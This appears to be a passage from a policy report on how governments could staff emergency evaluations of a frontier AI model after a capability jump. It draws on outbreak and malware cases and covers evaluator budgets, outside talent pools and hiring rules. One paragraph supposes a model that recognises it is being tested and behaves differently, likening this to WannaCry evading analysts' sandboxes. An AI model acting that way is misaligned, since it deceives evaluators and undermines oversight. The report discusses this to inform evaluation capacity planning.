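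Finally, the investigators could examine a sample of the threat, whether a swab, a file or a page of code. This was necessary but not sufficient. Security companies shared Stuxnet samples generously, and F-Secure's *Stuxnet, Once Again* (Mikko, 2011) reports that Symantec gathered more than 3,000 unique samples from several companies. But the companies lacked a group of people who between them understood malware, controllers and centrifuges.

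Private companies made most of the first discoveries, but governments also helped. Hutchins saw the hospital reports on a platform that belonged to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and a state institute confirmed Viana's finding and took it to the WHO. A government that wants quick help from outsiders after a capability jump could start by giving them somewhere to report and having staff who can reproduce a result.

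### The wait to learn how dangerous it was

On 28 November 2021, two days after Omicron was named, WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021) reported that it was not yet clear whether the variant spread more easily than others. Scientists told Cocks that answering the main questions, including how severe it was, would take three or four weeks, which turned out to be about right.

*Early assessment of the clinical severity of the SARS-CoV-2 omicron variant* (Wolter, Jassat and colleagues, 2022) gave an early national estimate based on hospital records drawn on 21 December. The researchers linked South African data on cases, laboratory tests, virus genomes and hospital admissions. They used the missing S gene as a stand-in for Omicron because sequencing every sample would have been far too slow. Of the people with that result, 2.4% were admitted to hospital, compared with 12.8% of those infected with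 other variants over the same two months. After adjusting for age and other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of admission were about 80% lower for the suspected Omicron cases.

Even then, researchers could not tell how much of the difference in severity came from a milder virus and how much from existing immunity. Extra statisticians would not have sped this up much, because the study needed three weeks of follow-up to see what happened to the patients. By 16 December, Omicron had already reached 87 countries. *Changing character and waning impact of COVID-19 at a tertiary centre* reports that later studies confirmed the early signs of milder illness, and it found the same pattern at a Cape Town hospital.

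Even counting WannaCry's victims was hard. The usual early figure was 200,000 computers. Two weeks later, Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimated that the program had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines and reached another two to three million without locking them. By then, the company's public counter had become less reliable because thousands of curious people were clicking on links to the address it monitored (MalwareTech, *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy*, 2017).

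Measuring the effect on patients took longer still. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), published that October, found that the attack had affected at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, but health officials did not yet know the full extent of the disruption. Two years later, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) used hospital statistics to calculate the effect in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients during the week of the attack, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The researchers found no rise in deaths, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm.

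US government analysts gave the Log4Shell software flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 on 10 December, the day after it became public. The score reflected how easy the flaw was to exploit, not how much damage they expected. An attack was simple, required no special privileges and did not depend on a user doing anything. Seven months later the Cyber Safety Review Board found, "somewhat surprisingly", that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, though it warned that nobody had authoritative figures. The experts may have overestimated the threat, or their warnings may have prompted defensive work that limited the attacks, since a single federal department had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

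Japanese regulators took a month to give the Fukushima accident its final rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, which runs to 7. They rated it 4 on 12 March 2011, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April. Most of the release happened in March, so the last change came mainly from better estimates of how much radiation had escaped. The UN's committee on radiation published its full assessment of doses and health effects in 2014.

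The gap has much the same cause each time. Experts can identify a threat by examining it, but its severity also depends on the surroundings, such as how many people are immune, which computers lack an update, or which way the wind is blowing. This information is slow to collect, and someone else often holds it. In the invented case of Tern, evaluators could confirm the three software flaws in a laboratory and still not know how many hospitals run the affected software.

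### How well the comparison fits AI

Several features of these cases would also apply to a sudden jump in AI capability. The right specialists are scarce, especially those who can work across two fields, as with Stuxnet. Decisions can't wait for complete evidence. Even very good people are likely to make mistakes early on. Viana doubted a correct result, and Hutchins's employee misread what the code did. In both cases, somebody corrected the mistake by repeating the work. Hutchins's check is a good example to follow when rerunning Tern's attacks without the company's engineers, because he changed one condition, ran the program again and had his answer in minutes.

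The most serious difference between these cases and AI is who holds the sample. Lancet already had the swabs, and a friend could pass Hutchins a copy of WannaCry. The developer controls access to an unreleased model, so the comparison fits a downloadable model like GLM-5.2 much better than it fits Tern.

The comparison is weaker still because test results for an AI model depend on how well testers elicit its abilities. Two teams can test the same model and reach very different conclusions, whereas every competent laboratory will find the same genome in a virus. Malware offers a partial precedent. An analyst at Cisco's security group ran Hutchins's copy of WannaCry and saw nothing happen, because the web address was live by then. Hutchins suspected that its makers had wanted it to quit whenever it was running in an analyst's test environment. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently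 poses a similar problem. But Hutchins could read WannaCry's code to see what it would do, and evaluators cannot yet work out everything a frontier model can do from its weights.

New abilities in a model also have no fixed sign. Lancet's technicians knew what a normal test looked like, so they noticed when a gene was missing. A model's new ability may go unnoticed until someone gives the model the right task. The closest equivalent to routine screening is a standard set of tests that evaluators run on every new model, like UK AISI's hacking tasks, but it will miss any ability the tests don't cover.

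New versions of a threat also appear quickly in other fields, so AI differs from them less in this respect than it first appears. South African laboratories had collected samples of two close relatives of Omicron, BA.2 and BA.3, before WHO named Omicron. Altered copies of WannaCry appeared about a day after the outbreak, and researchers reported four more flaws in Log4j before the end of December 2021. But experts could quickly tell what each of these was because they knew its predecessor. A new version of an AI model may differ from the last in exactly what evaluators measured, as the two versions of Mythos Preview did.

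AI evaluators have some advantages too. A company may call them in before anyone outside can use the model, and they can run many copies of a test at once instead of waiting for patients to recover. But before a release there are no victims to count, so the first assessment of Tern would resemble the Log4Shell score. It could be right about what an attacker could do but a poor guide to how much damage would follow. The five cases are therefore better evidence about what to prepare than about how many days an AI assessment will take.

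### Why famous cases mislead

These five cases are not a random sample. All have good written records, and in all of them somebody eventually noticed the threat, although one slow case was included deliberately. Quick successes get far more articles and official reviews than threats that specialists misjudged for years or never found.

Counting from the first signal also understates how long each threat went unidentified. McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, reports that Stuxnet's attacks ran from June 2009 to May 2010, so they were over before Ulasen read about the restarting computer. The Log4j flaw had been in the code since 2013. Even Omicron left earlier traces. Lister and McKenzie, in *How South African scientists discovered Omicron*, report that the amount of virus in Pretoria's waste water rose sharply at the end of October.

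Luck also helped in both cases, and governments cannot plan on it. Most BA.2 samples do not show the missing S gene, so the routine tests would have given no warning if BA.2 had spread first. WannaCry's makers could have left out the web address that stopped it.

A fairer record would start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every software flaw that scored 10.0 in a given year, and would include false alarms. For AI, it would cover every model that a company or government flagged as a possible jump in capability, along with what later tests found.

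Even that list would miss threats that nobody looked for. After South Africa reported Omicron, other countries banned travellers from the region, and some of the scientists received hate mail. Wolfgang Preiser, a virologist at Stellenbosch University, told Cocks he feared that other countries would conclude it was better not to look. An AI company might reach the same conclusion if phoning early about a model like Tern prevented it from releasing the model.

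## How many qualified evaluators do governments already employ?

On the first evening, a government can put only its core team to work, meaning the evaluators it employs permanently. Britain has one of the largest known core teams, with more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. CAISI, its American counterpart, had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025. Intelligence agencies and national laboratories employ more evaluators, but their numbers are secret or scattered.

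### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI's staff included specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity in November 2025, according to LawAI. In July 2026 Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI still had a few dozen people at most. CAISI also writes standards, briefs officials and negotiates with companies, so a reasonable guess is that 15 to 25 of its people could work directly on a capability jump. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

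Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In spring 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the operating budget at about $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

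The Institute for Progress also published the assumptions behind its cost estimates, and these allow a rough conversion from money to people. Each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads such as benefits and offices. The institute adds 10% for other costs, then another 18% for contractors and computing power. That comes to

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per person.

| Annual budget | What the figure is | Staff it would pay for |
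|---|---|---|
| $10m | CAISI's money from Congress | 22 |
| $15m | The same, with half the loan | 33 |
| $20m | Ceiling in a House bill | 44 |
| $27m | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84m | Institute for Progress's estimate of the full need | 185 |

The first row is very close to LawAI's count, so CAISI's budget is enough to explain the size of its staff. The conversion is crude because it assumes that administrators and senior scientists cost the same. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the House bill, told a hearing that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million a year, which would pay for about 220 people.

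Counts of the British team differ because they cover different people. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put UK AISI's staff at roughly 100 in May. AISI's website lists more than 100 technical staff separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total staff must exceed 100. Some of the technical staff do research that would be little help in an emergency, such as a study of whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Others do the kind of work Tern would require. The team that attacks safeguards got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute published its first findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

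The British government has backed the institute with £360 million in total. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News put its annual budget at about eight times CAISI's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer included the loan in CAISI's total and ABC News did not. Both imply a British budget of $80 to 90 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate laboratory working on AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

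### How Britain hired so quickly

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government funded with £100 million in 2023. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June, the department responsible for AI had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier models.

The taskforce measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 50 in early September to 150 by the end of October. It signed agreements with outside testing organisations while it was still hiring. In November Sunak turned it into a permanent institute.

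Money and the prime minister's attention clearly helped, as did the appeal of the work. Staff below senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined.

Combined years of experience can make a team look stronger than it is, since one veteran can add ten years. Even so, going from one researcher to a working team in about four months is very fast for permanent government hiring, though far too slow for a case like Tern, where ministers want an answer by Monday. Britain could respond to Mythos Preview within days in 2026 because it had started hiring three years earlier.

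### Other governments

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. That total included lawyers, economists and people who manage research grants, and only one of the office's units specialised in AI safety. Comparing this total with UK AISI's 100 technical staff would therefore overstate Europe's ability to test a model.

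The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar institutes, and South Korea opened one in November 2024. Several are small or borrow their staff. Canada's began with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about 10 million a year. France linked four existing public bodies instead of creating a new one, Singapore gave the role to a university research centre, and Korea placed its institute inside a state electronics laboratory. These arrangements give governments access to good engineers without new hiring, but those engineers have other work and other managers. Head counts for these institutes are hard to find, but most probably have few permanent evaluators.

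### Expertise outside the institutes

The US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories probably have the largest American pool of people with relevant skills outside the intelligence agencies. One of LawAI's interviewees thought they had more AI expertise than people generally realise and less severe staff shortages than elsewhere. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technologists in federal offices, notes that three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, combine classified facilities with deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If Tern's new skill had been in biology, these three would have been the obvious places to look for specialists.

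The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group already connects some of these people. CAISI oversees it, and its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, it is designed for rapid response. TRAINS pools the government's existing experts without adding any, and most of them have full-time jobs in their own agencies.

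The NSA now has the leading official role in assessing how well AI models can hack. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA to develop a classified set of tests for this ability in advanced models. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role, although Horizon notes that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations.

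Little is public about how the NSA does this work. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. LawAI struggled even to estimate how many AI specialists the agency has. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that companies can decline to hand over a model but cannot see or contest the test that labels it.

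Keeping the tests secret makes sense. Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they score well on familiar questions without having the broader ability. Secrecy about staffing does more harm, because officials planning a surge outside the NSA cannot tell whether its centre could spare 5 evaluators or 50, or whether it would need outside help itself.

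The NSA programme's tests measure hacking, so they would not detect a jump in biological capabilities. The White House has told developers that the programme excludes models with public weights, which leaves models like GLM-5.2 to CAISI.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is similarly secretive, but its links with UK AISI are easier to see. The institute shares unpublished research with selected government agencies and recruits from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. In an emergency, these personal connections may matter more than how many AI specialists GCHQ has, because someone at the institute already knows whom to call.

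American officials could not count their own experts either. LawAI's interviewees knew of no comprehensive government database of AI security experts cleared to see classified information. In 2023, government auditors found that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its AI workforce. LawAI's first recommendation is for each agency to list its experts, with their skills and clearances. This would cost little, and CAISI could use the lists to find experts at short notice.

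### Departures and political pressure in Washington

An agency can lose a specialist team faster than it built one. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024. LawAI reports that by late 2025 a number of them had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave with pay. The corps mainly helped the department use AI, so few of its members were evaluators in the sense used here, but a hiring drive for evaluators could face the same problem. CISA, which is central to the June order, has lost about a third of its staff over a year and is on its third acting director, according to Horizon.

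The Commerce Department created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It nearly did not survive the federal workforce cuts that began in early 2025, when most of its employees were still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss. *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (Axios, 2025) credits its survival to pressure from Congress, support from technology companies and the staff's technical skill.

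CAISI then lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

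Administration officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication continue.

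The pause cannot have been total at first, because in July CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and its joint findings on Kimi K3. Both models were Chinese, so officials may have been stricter about American ones, but no public document confirms this. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. If that continues, outside evaluators will find it harder to learn CAISI's methods before an emergency, and CAISI may find it harder to recruit researchers who want colleagues to see their work.

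In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Three senior people are a large part of such a small team. ABC News later reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

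Critics fear that this will let politicians soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Supporters expect it to bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. CAISI's tests had little effect on the export-control decision in June, and experts who work close to the decision-makers are harder to overlook. They are also easier to pressure, and outsiders could not tell whether that had happened unless the results were published.

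Britain's institute has also changed leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's budget was growing during these changes, so they look much less like a threat to its work.

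### A bigger core team or a better surge?

LawAI and the Institute for Progress both think the United States has too few evaluators. LawAI would concentrate on ways to bring in outsiders, while the Institute for Progress wants a much larger CAISI.

The main arguments for a surge are cost and the need for current, varied skills. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, while leading researchers can earn millions, so no affordable permanent team could cover every field in depth. LawAI also judged in 2025 that a government shrinking its workforce was unlikely to hire many AI experts permanently. Budget requests made in 2026 weaken that last argument, though Congress had not passed the larger sums by the summer.

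Supporters of a bigger core team reply that permanent evaluators would have plenty to do between jumps, because most of the work has to happen before an emergency. Someone must build the tests, run them on each new model and learn what a normal result looks like. Building the tests can be slow. CAISI and Scale AI announced their agreement in February 2025 and released their first set of tests, 600 chemistry questions, 20 months later in October 2026.

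A bigger team could also direct newcomers and check their work. LawAI notes that people on short assignments struggle to fill management roles. In an emergency, an outsider may know more about the latest models than anyone at CAISI but not know which results a minister needs or which secrets the report must leave out.

The most ambitious plan for a core team is "CAISI+", from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up, partly for highly secure computers. Its director could warn the president directly and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The plan would address CAISI's lack of influence as well as its lack of staff. But CAISI+ would need at least 18 months to reach full capacity, and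 a director who depends on the president's goodwill might hesitate to use those powers.

The Institute for Progress proposes two possible sizes for CAISI. A "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and set baseline standards. An "equipped" version, at $84 million, could carry out every relevant task in the administration's AI plan.

The formula for extra staff helps to compare these options. In the same hypothetical evaluation, with 200 person-days of shareable work and 4 days that nobody can shorten, the results are:

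| Core team | Outsiders | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 24 |
| 10 | 20 untrained | 16 |
| 20 | None | 14 |
| 10 | 20 trained | 11.3 |
| 30 | None | 10.7 |
| 20 | 20 trained | 9.4 |

Ten extra permanent evaluators, who would cost about $4.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rates, would save more time than twenty untrained outsiders. But twenty trained outsiders would be almost as useful as twenty permanent hires, who would cost about $9 million a year whether or not there was a jump. These comparisons assume that everyone on the core team is free to help, and they leave out the work a permanent team does between emergencies.

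Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a government can keep outsiders trained. If it can, a surge is good value. If their training lapses, or half of them cannot come, the money would be better spent on the core team. A team of 20 with a full programme of evaluations also has little time to train outsiders, so it makes sense to enlarge CAISI first, at least to the $26 million version, and have the new staff train them.

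The two sides agree on more than their main proposals suggest. LawAI calls permanent capacity important, and the Institute for Progress sets aside money for outside contractors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI needed more resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Evaluators who came from industry for two years and then went back would bring recent knowledge, and so would their replacements. CAISI would have to recruit and train people constantly, but its former employees would already know its tools and could return in an emergency.

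## How many qualified people work outside government, and how many could come?

Nobody knows how many people outside government could evaluate a frontier model. Published counts range from a few hundred to several thousand, depending on whom they include, and most of those people could not start work for a government within days. Under one set of plausible assumptions, six people from a pool of 1,000 in the United States could start that quickly.

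### Published counts

The best-known count, in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, is of roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI accounts for about 200 of the 373 and xAI for two or three, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Olson (2026), who drew on these figures in the March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called the estimate rough, and its definition of safety work is loose.

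Only some of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff could test a model like Tern, because their jobs are very different. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* summarises the testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety committee, in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. One team works on guardrails and evaluations, and another on the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. Others train models to follow human values, write the rules for how models should behave, or carry out investigations.

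A wider count, from the online guide *Safety Research & Resources*, puts the whole field at the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical staff at 68 organisations in 2025, plus about 500 people in policy and governance. The technical figure is an intuitive guess based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One organisation appeared twice, and the figure for Google DeepMind was probably too low. The count also includes many people who study how models work inside, which is a different skill from measuring what models can do.

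The same guide cites a much higher estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks. This estimate is higher mainly because it includes researchers at large companies and universities that aren't called AI safety organisations. The counts overlap, so they can't be added together. They also cover more than the American pool, since Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London.

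No published count covers evaluators alone, so the best guide to their number is the size of the specialist organisations. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had 35 staff in mid-2026, according to *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries*. It was struggling to recruit researchers even with salaries of up to $503,000, well over twice what most staff at UK AISI can earn, so low government pay explains only part of the shortage.

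### Why there is no register

A president can order federal agencies to list their experts, but nobody can order companies, universities and nonprofits to do the same. LawAI found that several people and organisations had tried to keep unofficial lists. Companies are especially reluctant to help, because the number of experts they have in each area would reveal their research plans. Any list also goes out of date within months as people change jobs and new groups form.

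NIST, CAISI's parent agency, runs a consortium that had more than 280 outside organisations as members in late 2025. This is the nearest thing to a starting point for an estimate, but membership shows only that an organisation is interested in AI safety, not that it employs anyone who could test a frontier model.

### Who counts as qualified?

The largest group is people who can run an existing test. Most competent machine-learning engineers could do this with good instructions and a working set-up, so there must be many thousands of them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that plenty of companies already evaluate AI systems for clients, including the defence contractor Booz Allen. But Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and skip questions such as how much a model's answers change with the prompt. AI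 agents have reduced the need for people to run existing tests.

Far fewer people can design a new test, and existing tests are most likely to fail during a capability jump. The designer has to decide what would count as evidence of a dangerous ability, build a task the model can't solve by a shortcut, and tell whether a failure came from the model or from the set-up. For Tern, the task might be set in a mock substation network with live defenders. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so this skill is becoming more valuable. Judging by the published counts, the number of people worldwide who have it is probably in the hundreds.

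The smallest group of qualified people is those who can design tests of AI in hacking or biology, where the danger is greatest. American agencies have many good cyber specialists, but one of LawAI's interviewees described an acute shortage of people who could manage a project combining AI and hacking. Such a manager needs technical skill, an understanding of how the two fields overlap, and experience running projects. No count exists of the people who can design tests in either hacking or biology. A government could probably name most of them, and it would be wise to do so before it needs them.

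A call for "AI experts" would mostly reach people who can run existing tests. The request has to describe the task.

### Where they work

| Where | Published size | Good at | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | About 373 safety staff at four companies | The newest models | Shares in the company, foreign nationality, very high pay |
| Large technology and security firms | None found | Protecting models and networks at scale | High pay, shares, urgent work for customers |
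| Federally funded research centres | None found for evaluators | Government work; many staff hold clearances | Too few people to meet the need alone |
| Universities | None found | Theory and specialised methods | Scattered, often foreign, unused to emergencies |
| Nonprofit evaluators | METR: 35 | Designing evaluations | Small and heavily booked |
| Independent researchers | None found | Narrow specialities | Hard to find; few formal credentials |

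According to LawAI, the private sector has the highest concentration of talent. The companies that build frontier models employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, who work daily with the systems most likely to cause a crisis. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon employ a higher proportion of US citizens, particularly in security jobs that involve government contracts. Start-ups can also have relevant experts. If the jump affected military drones, for example, governments might call on engineers at Anduril or Shield AI, which make autonomous weapons systems.

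Federally funded research centres are private bodies that do research for a government sponsor. RAND has studied how to protect model weights, MITRE attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory builds AI tools for the military. LawAI considers these centres the easiest source of help in the near term, because their staff already know how government works and the contracts are in place. This is a convincing argument about administrative readiness, but it is much less clear whether their staff have recent experience with the most capable models.

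Doctoral students who study ways to attack AI models are good candidates because they usually own no shares in an AI company and can sometimes take a summer off to work for a government. But a jump in capability may well come during term. Students also move on every few years, so a list of them needs constant updating. Some universities run research centres that the Defense Department sponsors, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, and these are much easier to call on than a professor with a small research group.

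Staff at nonprofits are more likely to be US citizens than staff at large technology companies, partly because small organisations can rarely afford to sponsor visas. Independent researchers have no employer who could refuse to release them. But some have only a bachelor's degree, which counts against them in government hiring.

### From 1,000 people to six

The following illustrative calculation for the United States starts with 1,000 people who have relevant AI skills and removes those who could not join classified work within three days. The last column assumes that the government had cleared most of them beforehand.

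| Step | Share who pass | People left | With advance clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Meet citizenship rules | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Work in the field needed | 30% | 150 | 150 |
| Have no disqualifying financial interest | 50% | 75 | 75 |
| Employer releases them within three days | 40% | 30 | 30 |
| Hold a security clearance | 20%, or 80% in advance | 6 | 24 |

The hypothetical evaluation would take ten insiders 24 days. Adding six trained newcomers would cut that to about 17 days, and adding 24 would cut it to between 10 and 11. New security clearances usually take months, so a government cannot go from six newcomers to 24 once the need arises. In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, the Washington advocacy group ARI urges Congress to create a pool of experts who already hold clearances.

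Most of these shares are guesses, but there is some evidence on citizenship. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59% of new AI doctorates in the United States. If the pool had the same mix, 410 people would pass the first step, and the final figures would be about 5 and 20. Doctorates are an imperfect guide, since many good evaluators don't have one and some graduates later become citizens.

The share of the pool in the right field changes most from one emergency to another. For a jump in hacking ability, 30% may be reasonable. If the jump were in biology and only 3% of the pool could test for it, the same calculation would give less than one person, or two to three if people were cleared in advance.

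Employers might release fewer than 40%. LawAI warns that a crisis makes experts more valuable to their own organisations just when a government asks for them. The clearance figure is an average, and is probably too high for an AI company and too low for a research centre like MITRE.

#### Work that needs no clearance

Citizenship and clearance matter mainly for secret work. Rerunning Tern's attacks on a test network might involve no secrets at all, whereas finding out which substations run the affected software would. If a government dropped both requirements for the unclassified part, the same pool would supply

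1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 60 people,

ten times as many as before. Dividing the work in this way costs little, and officials could decide in advance which tasks belong on which side.

An export-control order on Tern like the one on Anthropic's models in June would bar foreign evaluators even from unclassified tests, unless officials exempted them.

#### The shares are not independent

Multiplying the shares gives the right answer only if each share is measured among the people who passed the previous step. Suppose, for example, that 20% of the original 1,000 people held a clearance. Only citizens can hold these clearances, so all 200 holders would be among the 500 citizens, and the rate among citizens would be 40%. If the other steps removed cleared and uncleared people at the same rate, using 40% instead of 20% would raise the final count from six people to 12.

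Financial interests also reduce the number who could come. The people who know the newest models best tend to work at AI companies, where pay often includes shares. If only 20% of the 150 people in the right field had no such interests, rather than half, the estimate would fall to two or three people.

These connections also affect which experts remain. A researcher at a federally funded centre is likely to pass the checks on citizenship, shareholdings and security clearance, while an engineer at an AI company may fail all three. The final six might therefore work very well with government but have little recent experience with frontier models. For Tern, officials should check that at least one or two of them have tested a leading model in the past few months.

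### Competing demand

The calculation so far assumes that one government is the only organization seeking these experts. In a real emergency, Tern's developer would need its own evaluators to find out how far the problem went and to rebuild the safeguards. Rival developers would want their evaluators to check whether their own models could do the same thing, and hospitals and power companies would be calling security firms. If this competition halved the share of people whose employers released them, the number available with advance clearance would fall from 24 to 12.

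Other governments would want help too, and many would turn to the same few organisations. American agencies could also compete with one another. LawAI points out that they have no way to share recruitment information as it happens, so three agencies might each count on the same 24 people.

Companies are also hiring evaluators for routine work. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On 3 December the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business, agreed to hire an outside auditor and form internal teams to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the month. The internal teams will require more people with the same skills. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor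 model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The auditors' work will overlap only partly with an emergency assessment. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also agreed to announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Checking such controls differs from measuring how well a model can hack, though a good evaluator could do either.

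On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire among them. He considers them good picks but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In October, six METR staff were also due to receive employee-style access, according to Irwin (2026) in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. That was roughly one in six of METR's staff, if it still had about 35.

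New laws could add to this demand. Illinois passed a law in July that requires audits of whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A stronger bill in Massachusetts, which legislators were still negotiating in mid-November, would require a yearly audit and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. If the bill applied to one model from each of six companies, and each assessment took 200 person-days, the 18 assessments a year would take 3,600 person-days. That is about 16 people working full-time, compared with METR's 35, and it doesn't include the yearly audits. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits.

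Companies might hire auditors from outside the existing evaluation groups. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider those groups too close to the leading AI companies. If the signatories hired general contractors instead, the groups' specialists would have more time to work for governments, but the audits would probably be weaker.

Over several years, this demand should enlarge the pool, because audits create paid work and give newcomers practice. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, told Irwin that the staffing problem could be overcome but would take a concerted effort. But the six companies had only four weeks to find their auditors, so they could hire only people who already had the skills, including some whom a government might want to call in January.

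## Which laws let a government bring in outside experts quickly?

An American federal agency generally may not accept unpaid help unless a law allows it, and filling an ordinary job means advertising the post and ranking the applicants. Agencies have three main ways to avoid that process: a loan from a university or nonprofit, an appointment as an expert or consultant, and an appointment under a list of exceptions called Schedule A. Any of these could bring in an evaluator for a few weeks, but is unlikely to do so within days unless the agency has finished most of the paperwork, including any security clearance, before the emergency.

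### Loans from universities and nonprofits

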